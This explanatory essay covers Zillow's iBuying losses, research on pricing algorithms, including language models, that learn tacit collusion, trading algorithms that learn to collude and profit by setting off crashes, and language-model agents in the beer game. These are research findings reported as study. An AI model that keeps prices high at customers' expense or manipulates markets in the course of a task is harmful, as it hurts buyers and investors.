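Since 2006 Zillow has published the Zestimate, a computer-generated estimate of a home's value, which now covers more than 100 million American homes. In April 2018 the company began buying houses itself through its Zillow Offers program. Opendoor had started a similar business in 2014. People in the industry call such firms iBuyers, short for instant buyers.

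An owner who wanted to sell asked for an offer online. Zillow's algorithm predicted what the house would sell for in a few months, and one of more than 100 analysts checked the figure against comparable sales. If the owner liked the offer, an inspector visited and Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs. It then bought the house, fixed it up and put it on the market. According to the federal court in Seattle in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), Zillow sped up the process in some areas in February 2021 by using the Zestimate as the initial offer, with no pricing expert involved.

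Zillow meant to make no more than 2 percent on a resale, so that owners wouldn't feel cheated, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021). It expected to earn most of its money from fees and services such as title insurance. Two percent of a $400,000 house is $8,000, so Zillow's price estimates had to be very accurate. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, wanted to buy 5,000 houses a month by 2024 and told investors that the business would be consistently profitable only at scale, Fortune (2021) reported.

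### From too few houses to too many

Zillow bought 1,856 houses in the first quarter of 2021, well short of its target, and 3,805 in the second. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On October 18 it confirmed that it would sign no more contracts to buy houses that year, and blamed a backlog of renovations. On November 2 it announced that it was closing Zillow Offers.

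Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter, or roughly $31,000 for every house it bought that quarter, because it had paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had yet to take over. The division lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. Zillow also cut about 25% of its workforce of more than 6,400.

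### Adverse selection

Adverse selection happens when one side of a deal knows more than the other, so the deals that go through tend to be bad for the side that knows less. A homeowner, for example, knows about a damp basement or a noisy neighbor, but databases usually don't include such details.

Suppose a firm offers to buy 100 houses, each worth $400,000, at the prices it estimates they are worth. Half of its estimates are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. The owners know what their houses are worth and sell only for more than that. The 50 owners offered $380,000 refuse, and the 50 offered $420,000 accept. The firm loses $20,000 on every house it buys, or $1 million in all, even though its estimates are right on average.

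Real iBuyers can survive because some owners will accept a lower price to sell quickly. Suppose 20 of the 100 owners, ten in each half, have to move soon and would accept up to $40,000 less than their house is worth. The firm's results, before repairs and other costs, then depend on how it adjusts its estimates.

| Offer | Houses bought | Average result per house | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate minus $25,000 | 10 | $5,000 gain | $50,000 gain |
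| Estimate minus $15,000 | 60 | $1,700 gain | $100,000 gain |
| Estimate | 60 | $13,300 loss | $800,000 loss |
| Estimate plus $28,000 | 100 | $28,000 loss | $2.8 million loss |

In this example, the firm makes money only if it bids below its own estimates, but if it bids too far below them, it buys hardly any houses. Adding $28,000, or 7 percent of a house's value, gets rid of adverse selection because every owner accepts, but the firm then overpays for every house.

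Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found signs of adverse selection in iBuyers' purchases. The data run from 2013 to 2018, according to Stanford's business school, where two of the four researchers work. On average, iBuyers paid 3.6 percent less than other buyers for similar houses in the same zip code at the same time. They bought none of the hardest quarter of houses to price from recorded features, and among the houses they did buy, they earned their lowest returns on those that were harder to price. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but a firm might also do badly on unusual houses simply because fewer people want them.

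The researchers also built a model of the market. When they removed the simulated iBuyers' ability to tell good houses from bad ones, the firms' share of sales fell from about 5 percent to just over 1 percent. A buyer that slowed down to inspect everything, and so had perfect information but no speed, had almost no customers, because the owners were paying for speed. The valuation error in the example above is 5 percent, and Tomasz Piskorski, one of the four researchers, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that an error just above 5 percent can be enough to make an iBuyer's market share collapse.

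RealTrends (2021) includes an anecdote about an agent who told his client to take Zillow's offer right away. Zillow later listed the house for $42,000 less than it had paid, and the agent thought nobody at Zillow had looked at the property's history.

Adverse selection can't explain the whole collapse. It affects iBuyers all the time, including in early 2021, when Zillow was making more on its resales than it had planned. It better explains why Zillow missed its purchase target. In Buchak and colleagues' model, iBuyers also struggle in very hot markets, because owners of good houses can sell quickly without accepting a discount. House prices were rising fast that spring. Barton later said that of the people who asked Zillow for an offer and went on to sell their home, only 10 percent sold it to Zillow.

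### Predicting prices months ahead

Zillow's explanation was that it couldn't predict prices well enough. An iBuyer has to know what a house will be worth at resale, and Buchak and colleagues found that only about half of iBuyers' houses sold within three months. Barton told shareholders that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we ever expected possible".

The forecasts missed in both directions. Prices rose faster than Zillow expected early in the year, so it earned about 5.5 percent before interest on the houses it sold in the first quarter. By the fall, it expected to lose 5 to 7 percent on the houses it still held.

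Errors like these would nearly have cancelled out if Zillow had traded the same number of houses each time, but it bought far more when its offers were high. It made 5.5 percent on 1,965 houses in the first quarter, and stood to lose about 6 percent on the 9,680 it bought in the third. If all these houses were equally expensive, the average across them would be a loss of about 4 percent. This is much like adverse selection, except that the owners are choosing to sell at a time when the firm overpays.

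Forecasting risk was a good reason to close the business. At 5,000 purchases a month and four months to resell each house, Zillow would have held 20,000 houses. A 7 percent error on houses worth $400,000 each would have cost $560 million, and the company had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. Forecasting risk is a weaker explanation for the losses Zillow had already taken, because the housing market had cooled only slightly when it wrote down the value of the houses it held.

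### Project Ketchup

In the spring of 2021 a senior vice president told colleagues that the shortfall in purchases was "code red", according to someone at the meeting who spoke to Parker and Putzier. Zillow was also falling behind Opendoor. It responded with a plan to catch up, called Project Ketchup, and deliberately offered more for houses than its algorithm and analysts estimated they were worth. Its system applied these increases automatically. One of them, the "gross pricing overlay", could raise an offer by up to 7 percent.

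The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by Zillow shareholders, gives more detail from unnamed former employees. One recalled a first increase of about 4 percent around the end of May and a total of 7 to 8 percent by July, averaged across the country. Another said the system added $75,000 to a house he had priced at $800,000. He said a related kind of add-on appeared in about 10 percent of offers at first and 90 percent by September.

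Some increase in offers made sense, because Zillow was making a return of 5.5 percent and had told investors that it aimed to keep its return on each house within 2 percent of zero. Raising offers by 4 percent would have reduced the return to about 1.5 percent. But an increase of 7 or 8 percent would have turned the profit of almost 6 percent that Zillow reported for the second quarter into a loss of 1 or 2 percent. If the former employee remembered the add-ons correctly, they can therefore account for more than half of the swing to a loss of 5 to 7 percent. The slowing market and delays in reselling probably account for most of the rest.

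The target also increased Zillow's losses by raising the number of houses it bought. If Zillow had bought only as many in the third quarter as in the first, the same loss per house would have produced a write-down of about $58 million instead of $304 million. Zillow bought one of the extra houses from Karin and George Dorsett in Florida. Local agents had suggested listing it at $440,000, though they said it might sell for more, and one broker wanted a 5 percent fee. Zillow offered just over $450,000 and charged 0.1 percent. The Dorsetts made roughly $31,000 more than they would have by selling at $440,000 and paying the broker's fee. By November Zillow had cut its asking price three times, to $467,500.

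According to the complaint, Zillow also reduced the renovation costs it deducted from offers by doing less work on each house and paying contractors less. Many contractors turned the jobs down, and unrepaired houses piled up. Holding a house cost about $225 a day, so a two-month delay cost $13,500, more than 3 percent of the price of a $400,000 house. Zillow blamed shortages of labor and materials, which were real that year, but its lower pay also gave contractors with other options good reason to decline.

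### How good the evidence is

Most of this comes from anonymous employees, some of whom the shareholders' lawyers selected to support a claim for damages. The Wall Street Journal's owner also owns a competitor of Zillow. However, the accounts broadly agree with one another and with the jump in purchases. They also fit Zillow's argument in court, recorded in the rulings that Zillow Group (2026) attached to its Supreme Court appeal, that it didn't reveal the manual overlays until after the period covered by the lawsuit. That argument makes little sense unless the overlays existed.

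It is less clear that people simply overruled a good model. One former employee said the company left the algorithm alone and added the overlays to its prices. Another believed the add-ons he saw reflected the machine learning team's view of where prices would be in 60 to 90 days. When analysts complained, that team insisted the amounts were correct. If the second employee was right, part of the overlay was a forecast, and Zillow's explanation overlaps with its critics'.

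The lawsuit won't settle this, because it was about what Zillow had told investors. In 2022, a judge ruled that Zillow's statements about its algorithms were potentially misleading if people were adding to the prices, according to a summary by the law firm Shearman. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal over the class action. Zillow's lawyers said the company had disclosed the risks of a venture that "simply did not work out" (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). A judge still had to approve the deal.

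### Opendoor and the other buyers

Opendoor and Offerpad, two other iBuyers, faced the same housing market and the same informed sellers, so they offer a rough comparison with Zillow. Both reported record revenue for the third quarter of 2021 but lost money. Neither closed, and both said after Zillow's pause that they were still buying.

In Phoenix, one of the biggest markets for iBuyers, the median price Zillow paid for a house rose from $351,000 in May to $475,000 in September, according to Mike DelPrete, a property technology analyst at the University of Colorado Boulder. By then its competitors had begun to buy less and pay less. Part of the rise may reflect bigger or better houses. But DelPrete also found that Zillow's asking prices in Phoenix were on average 6 percent lower than what it had paid for the same houses, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Zillow Home-Flipping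 Algorithm Outbid Buyers, Now Faces Selling Houses At a Loss*. He thought Zillow was reacting to the market two or three months late.

A Bank of America study of more than 300 of Zillow's listings found that the company had vastly overpaid in some cities (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*). KeyBanc Capital Markets looked at hundreds of listings nationwide and found two-thirds priced below what Zillow had paid, by an average of 4.5 percent.

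The comparison suggests that Zillow's own decisions caused much of its loss in 2021, but its rivals hadn't necessarily solved the forecasting problem. Mortgage rates rose sharply in 2022 and the housing market weakened. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion that year, and Redfin closed its house-buying business.

Opendoor was still buying and reselling houses in November 2026, but on a smaller scale. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $883 million, 44 percent less than a year earlier, and its operating loss was about 16 percent of revenue, according to StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026). After its third-quarter results, its shares fell 13 percent in a morning, to $1.56, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies (OPEN) Drops 13% After Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026). These results probably fit Buchak and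 colleagues' model, in which even iBuyers with perfect technology would handle only about 20 percent of sales.

### Accuracy on the wrong houses

Zillow's model was an optimizer, unlike the fixed rules behind the textbook's price and the flash crash. From June 2021 a neural network produced the Zestimate, and such a network learns by reducing the error in its predictions. By that standard it did well. In early 2022 Zillow gave the Zestimate's median error as 1.9 percent for homes on the market and 6.9 percent for other homes. Once an owner lists a house, the asking price is a strong clue to its value. But Zillow Offers appealed mostly to owners who wanted to avoid listing, so the less impressive figure was the relevant one. (Its final offers also drew on inspections and, in many cases, an analyst's opinion, so they were probably more accurate than that.)

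Even 6.9 percent was an average over homes in general, but Zillow needed accuracy on the homes whose owners would accept its offer. Accuracy across all homes was a proxy for this, and it failed as Goodhart's law predicts, because owners were more likely to accept an offer when Zillow had overestimated their home's value. Zillow could have done better with what it knew at the time, for example by training a model on the results of its own purchases. It had been buying houses for three years, and the first draft of Buchak and colleagues' paper dates from 2019.

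A better model would probably have lowered Zillow's offers and left it further behind its purchase target. Managers were willing to add 7 percent to the model's estimates, and they could have added 10 percent to a better model's. The number of houses bought was itself a proxy for a business big enough to make a profit, and in 2021 it seems to have done more harm than the proxy inside the model. Zillow Offers is therefore fairly good evidence of a misspecified objective, though one pursued mostly by people.

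They were also working with old information. In the second quarter Zillow made almost 6 percent on houses that it had mostly bought before the increases, while paying more for thousands of others that it wouldn't sell until the fall. Its 2 percent range couldn't stop this, because nobody knows the return on a house until it sells. The beer game's players made a similar mistake when they reordered beer that was already on its way.

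There were earlier signals. An analyst who reviewed houses that hadn't sold after 60 or 90 days told the shareholders' lawyers that he always concluded the add-on had made the price too high. A limit on unsold houses would have required no forecast. Zillow bought 6,648 more houses than it sold in the third quarter, so a cap of 5,000 would have forced it to slow down before the quarter ended.

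## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Zillow's offers mostly hurt Zillow. A pricing algorithm can also benefit its owner at customers' expense, if it learns that competing with other sellers reduces profit.

When two gas stations face each other across a road, either could win customers by cutting its price a few cents. But if the other matches the cut within the hour, both end up with the same customers and less money. Once both owners understand this, they may keep prices high without speaking, which economists call tacit collusion. It is usually legal, because competition law mainly prohibits agreements between competitors, and these owners haven't made one.

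### The Q-learning experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether algorithms could learn by themselves to keep prices high. They simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products that each cost $1 to make. If each firm charged whatever earned it the most given the other's price, both would charge about $1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist owning both would charge about $1.92. In every period, each firm's algorithm picked one of 15 prices between $1.43 and $1.97. The algorithm's objective was to maximize profit over time, with each period's profit counting 5 percent less than the one before.

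The algorithms use Q-learning, a simple way of learning by trial and error. Each one keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms might have charged last period (15 × 15 = 225 rows) and a column for each price it could charge next. Each entry estimates the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

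new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best estimate in the row for the new prices)

Each algorithm starts with no knowledge of demand and can't communicate with the other. At first it chooses prices at random, then gradually shifts toward the price with the highest estimate. It still chooses at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2 percent of the time after a million.

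Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 of these markets until the algorithms' choices stopped changing. They measured the profit gain, which is 0 percent at the competitive profit and 100 percent at the monopoly profit. It averaged 85 percent, and stayed between 70 and 90 percent when they varied how quickly the algorithms learned and how much they experimented. It fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common between two sellers but almost unknown among four.

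The next table, calculated from the experiment's demand formula, shows why cutting a price might not be profitable. Profits are per period, for every 100 potential customers.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| High prices | $1.78 | $1.78 | $32.3 | $32.3 |
| A undercuts B | $1.60 | $1.78 | $35.5 | $22.5 |
| Price war | $1.54 | $1.54 | $25.0 | $25.0 |
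| Monopoly | $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.7 | $33.7 |

Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period and then let it choose freely again. If both had been charging $1.78, the other algorithm dropped its price to about $1.54, however large the forced cut was, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. In the table, A gains about $3 in the period when it undercuts B but loses about $7 in the next. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The researchers therefore consider this real collusion, which to economists means that firms deter price cuts by punishing them. High prices alone would not establish collusion, because they could also come from algorithms that had failed to find the best price.

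### Slow learning and disputed punishments

With one typical group of settings, the algorithms needed 850,000 periods to settle. Amazon allowed its sellers one price change every 20 minutes, and at that pace settling would take 32 years. Profits begin to rise well before the end, and a firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms that had learned in different markets, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The gain took tens of thousands of periods to recover, or most of a year or longer at Amazon's pace. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned collusive prices much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs.

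Many learning algorithms don't collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard algorithms, not including Q-learning, in every possible combination. The firms sold identical products, and 25 of the 28 markets ended up near the competitive price. Q-learning may be prone to high prices because it updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) credits this explanation to the economist John Asker and his co-authors. If a low price does badly once, its estimate stays too low until the algorithm tries that price again. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) conclude that Q-learning algorithms with no memory of past prices should eventually reach the competitive price if they keep experimenting, but it can take an extremely long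 time.

The number of available prices also affects how high prices end up. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms for 2 million periods each. The average price ended up 64 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price when the algorithms had 15 prices to choose from, and 23 percent when they had 200. Calvano and colleagues had found a milder effect, a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices, but they trained their algorithms until the algorithms settled.

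Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also question whether the algorithms punish undercutting. In their replication, a forced price cut led to a price war and then a recovery, as it had in 2020. But a forced price increase had the same effect, and a price war after an increase makes little sense as a way to deter undercutting. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, prices returned to the same level or cycle from every possible starting point, so in those pairs they would have recovered whatever caused the disturbance.

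They then calculated the best reply to each algorithm's final strategy and found that it would have raised a firm's profit by 17.5 percent on average. A single price cut would not have raised profit, but a well-planned series of price changes would have. The algorithms don't find such a series because they have stopped experimenting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) similarly concludes that Q-learning firms never learn the value of undercutting their rivals.

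Calvano and colleagues have a partial answer. After a small forced price cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which is hard to explain if they were just drifting back to their earlier levels. Longer training also helps their case. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs of algorithms under the original stopping rule, the missed profit shrank to 10.4 percent.

Both groups find high prices in this market, but they disagree about how well the algorithms optimize their objective. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, each algorithm optimizes rather badly, and both firms benefit because neither algorithm is good enough to exploit the other. A better optimizer might then bring prices down, or it might learn to make real threats.

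### German gas stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for gas stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how margins changed at stations that adopted it. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

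A station might adopt the software because its local market was already changing, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which affect stations in many places and depend less on conditions at any one of them.

In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and her co-authors found that adopting the software raised margins (the price minus the wholesale cost) by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted the software and rose by 28 percent when both did. If the margin was normally 8 cents a liter, a 28 percent rise added just over 2 cents to the price.

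If the software had only estimated demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins also rose gradually, as one would expect if the programs were learning. But the researchers never observed the software itself, and they had no direct evidence that any company had behaved anticompetitively. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, notes that one supplier's software, from a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. Two stations using the same program might avoid competing because of how its designers wrote it, even if it had not learned to do so. The study is therefore weaker evidence that the software learned to reduce competition than that it reduced competition at all, for which the evidence is good.

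### Language models that set prices

A language model doesn't need years of practice in a market, because its developer has already trained it on a huge amount of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set each firm's prices in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. In each of 300 periods, the model received notes it had written for itself, the prices and its own results for up to 100 past periods, and instructions to maximize long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion, and the models could communicate only through their prices. At one price change every 20 minutes, 300 periods would take about four days.

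The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the model to explore different pricing strategies. The first added that the model should "not take actions which undermine profitability". The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The first brought profits close to the monopoly level, while the second led to an average price of about $1.69 and a profit gain of about 55 percent. The remark about lower prices didn't give the model new information, since GPT-4 agreed with it when the researchers asked about it under the first version. When a model with the first version competed against one with the second, the model with the second charged less and earned more. A seller whose competitor uses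 the first version therefore has a selfish reason to choose the more competitive wording.

The models' written plans help explain the high prices. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with a warning about price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions, and found an average price of $1.79, about 22 percent above the competitive level. (In simulated shops where language models can also send messages, some have used them to collude.)

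How much models collude also depends on their competitors. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They made some of the models patient by telling them to maximize profit over a long period, and made others short-sighted.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
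| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |

Three models took longer than two to reach high prices but ended up charging more. With five models, collusion almost disappeared. Differences in model size barely mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

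Access to competitors' prices seems especially important. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language models kept prices high when they read a full history that included the competitor's prices and set a new price every period. Prices moved toward the competitive level when two competing models instead received a summary every 25 periods and chose the probabilities of charging various prices. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) also found roughly competitive prices between two suppliers that couldn't see each other's decisions, although the game lasted only ten rounds. Online shops and gas stations display their prices publicly, so the experiments in which prices stayed high may be more realistic.

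### Trading algorithms

Slow learning is less of an obstacle in financial markets, where millions of trades can take place within days. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators who know something about what an asset is worth. If one of them buys a lot, the price rises and reveals part of that knowledge, which leaves less profit for the others. Together they would earn more if each traded less. Trading algorithms learned to do this by trial and error, without any agreement or communication.

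They did so in two ways. When there is little random trading in the market, the algorithms can learn to trade cautiously and to switch to aggressive trading if the price moves suspiciously far. When random trading is heavy, an aggressive strategy sometimes loses a lot through bad luck, and the algorithms abandon it even though it is profitable on average. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Researchers disagree about which better describes Q-learning algorithms that set shop prices.

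Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can't be collusion without an agreement. That is a fair complaint about the word, but whatever we call it, the speculators in the simulation make extra profits, liquidity falls, and prices contain less information about what assets are worth.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a later paper by the same researchers, studies algorithms that plan ahead (covered in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, 2026). Its simulated market also includes trend-following investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Suppose an asset is worth $100. The algorithms buy together and push the price to $105, trend followers carry it to $115, and the algorithms then sell together, which sets off a crash. The trend followers create the kind of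 feedback loop that can drive a flash crash, and the algorithms profit by starting it. However, outsiders can't easily tell how closely the simulation resembles the programs that trading firms use.

### RealPage and the law

A violation of US antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so two algorithms that separately learn to keep prices high may not break the law. The best-known case concerned shared data, which is easier to prosecute. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private rent and lease data, and that the software used this data to recommend rents to all of them.

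The department announced a settlement in November 2025 in which RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and to train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. RealPage also agreed to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Keppo and colleagues regard their experiment with unequal data as support for the theory behind the case. But the allegations were about pooled information, so the case provides little evidence about whether algorithms learn to collude by themselves.

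In October 2025, New York banned software that coordinates rents between landlords. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers other industries too. It prohibits companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. EU law lets firms adapt independently to competitors' prices but prohibits them from coordinating. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company is liable for illegal pricing even when an algorithm chose the price. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, similarly said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" in a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

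These rules don't cover separate algorithms that learn only from public prices. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could test a suspect algorithm in a simulated copy of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. They would probably need to test its competitors' algorithms too, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices fell most of the way to the competitive level when they paired algorithms that hadn't trained together.

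### Who bears the cost

A company that sets an algorithm to maximize profit gets what it asked for if profits rise. The objective leaves out customers' interests, as a human manager's often does. Competition normally protects customers even when the objective leaves them out, but these algorithms learn to weaken that protection, so the missing constraint is legal or social. This is a case of objective misspecification only if the owners also care about their customers or about staying within the law.

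Customers lose more than the firms gain. In Calvano and colleagues' market, raising both prices from $1.47 to $1.78 earns the two firms about $20 more per 100 potential customers but costs those customers about $27, including the value of purchases they no longer make.

Russell's remark about omitted variables only partly applies here. The objective omits customers' welfare, which falls, but not to an extreme. Above $1.92, the firms would lose more from missed sales than they gained from higher prices, so the objective limits the increase. Because the increase is limited, the harm is also hard to see. A price of $23.7 million is obviously too high for a book about flies, but $1.78 looks ordinary unless you know that competition would have made it $1.47.

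For the same reason, nobody knows where to set a price ceiling. Instructions not to collude are easier to write, and Keppo and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini responded to them. But a seller who profits from high prices has little reason to include such instructions unless those prices could lead to fines or damages. The authorities would first have to detect the harm for that to happen.

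## Language-model agents that manage stock, shops and prices

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human input. In the pricing experiments, language models had a single decision to make, but an agent can run a whole shop, including ordering stock, haggling with suppliers, setting prices and answering customers. Researchers have tried such agents in the beer game, in a simulated vending business and in real shops.

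### Four language models play the beer game

Long and colleagues had a language model play each of the four roles in the beer game. The rules, shared goal and customer demand were similar to those in Sterman's games, but each game lasted 25 weeks. They ran 30 identical games with each setup and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, in 12 cohorts, who had played under the same conditions.

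The choice of model mattered most. Without help, older models incurred about twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, had costs 33 percent lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, had costs 77 percent lower. With a budget limit and some shared information, the best setup had costs 80 percent lower.

Human performance is a weak standard of comparison in this game. Sterman's teams spent ten times his benchmark, so a team that cut its spending by 80 percent would still spend twice the benchmark. The averages also don't show how much costs varied between identical games. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the cost as a share of the average.

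| Model in all four seats | Average cost | Worst of 30 games | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The percentages and costs are slightly inconsistent. GPT-5 mini's figures imply that the students spent about 5,900 on average, and Qwen's imply about 6,900. The models easily beat the students' average on either figure, but GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than the average student team's.

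### The agent bullwhip

Demand was the same in all 30 games, so it can't explain why orders varied between them. Long and colleagues compared what each seat ordered in a given week, such as week 15, across the games. The retailer's orders hardly differed, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and the factory's differed most. Differences at a given seat also grew over time.

Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. It occurs when the variance across games in a given week's order is larger at one seat than at the seat nearer the customer, or when that variance grows over time. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders vary from week to week within one game.

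Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same situation may produce an order for 8 cases in one game and 12 in another. Some weeks later, the two games have different amounts of beer in stock, and the model responds to the difference. The supplier also responds to the different order it received. Orders diverged between games in this way even when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

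The paper splits the variance of an order into two parts:

total variance = variance due to demand + average variance when demand is held fixed

Most remedies for the bullwhip effect, such as sharing sales figures, reduce the first part. Better information about customers won't remove the second part, which comes from the agents themselves.

Long and colleagues tried to make the orders more consistent by asking the model the same question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer, but the orders still varied widely. They attribute this to the models having no sound ordering policy. The models overreact to backlogs and neglect beer already on order, as Sterman's players did, so asking again repeats the mistake.

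But a model that always made the same mistake would play every game the same way, so some of the votes were probably close. If a model facing a backlog answers "8" 52 percent of the time and "20" the other 48 percent, the most common of 100 answers will still be "20" about a third of the time, and one such order is enough to change the rest of the game.

### Budget limits and extra training

Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked any order that exceeded it, which stopped the agents from ordering enormous amounts when they ran out of beer. Costs fell by 41 percent with Llama 4 Maverick, by 25 percent with GPT-5 mini, and by only 3 percent with Qwen, which already ordered fairly sensibly. Llama's spread also narrowed, but only to 37 percent.

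Training had a larger effect. The researchers had Qwen play batches of simulated games with random demand, and reinforced the orders that led to lower costs than in other games of the same batch. In the standard game, this cut Qwen's average cost by 40 percent and halved the spread of its costs. Its worst game after training cost less than its average game before. No order in any of the 30 games reached 100 cases, even without a budget limit.

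The paper credits this improvement to feedback about the whole supply chain, but training one shared model on all four seats at once seems to have mattered more than rewarding it for the whole chain's results. The researchers tried four kinds of reward, and the best one judged each order by the later costs of the agent that placed it. The agents' original objective would look more like the cause if they had needed a reward for low total cost instead. When the researchers trained a separate model for each seat on that seat's own costs, extreme orders persisted.

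Rewording the objective also made a difference to older models, but almost none to newer ones. Telling GPT-4o mini to minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, instead of total costs, lowered its costs by 44 percent. Backlog and holding costs are the only costs in the game, so the new wording made the objective clearer without changing what the owners wanted.

### Less encouraging inventory tests

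Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) got worse results in *AIM-Bench*, which tested five models on five inventory problems. In the simplest, a newsvendor decides how many newspapers to buy for the day. If a newspaper costs $1 and sells for $4, each missed sale loses $3 of profit and each unsold copy loses $1, so the vendor should buy enough to meet demand on three days out of four. People tend to order too close to average demand, and so did most of the models. GPT-4.1 and one of Google's Gemini 2.5 models largely avoided this error but did poorly at preventing the bullwhip effect.

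More reasoning doesn't necessarily stop order variance from growing along the supply chain. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, compared DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which reason longer before answering. Every agent knew how demand was distributed, as the people in Croson and Donohue's experiment had. Order variance still grew along the chain, by about 80 percent with both DeepSeek models and 74 percent with both GPT models. But the reasoning models' orders were steadier overall, with an average variance of 29 for DeepSeek-R1 against 39 for DeepSeek-V3, and 31 for GPT-5 against 58 for GPT-4.1.

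Both figures are far below the average variance for people, which ran into the thousands, but a few erratic players account for most of that average. The medians were 12 to 23 for the models and 20 to 31 for people, so the typical model was only somewhat steadier than the typical person. A simple formula that tracked recent demand and counted beer already on order showed no statistically significant bullwhip effect.

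The two beer-game studies also reached different results on sharing information. In Jiang and colleagues' games, showing agents each other's stock and backlogs made orders steadier with all four models. Long and colleagues found that sharing similar data often worsened results, but that telling every agent what customers had bought that week reduced costs by between 7 and 38 percent with each model they tested. The studies used different models and patterns of demand, so a company would have to test information sharing on its own system.

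### Claude runs an office shop

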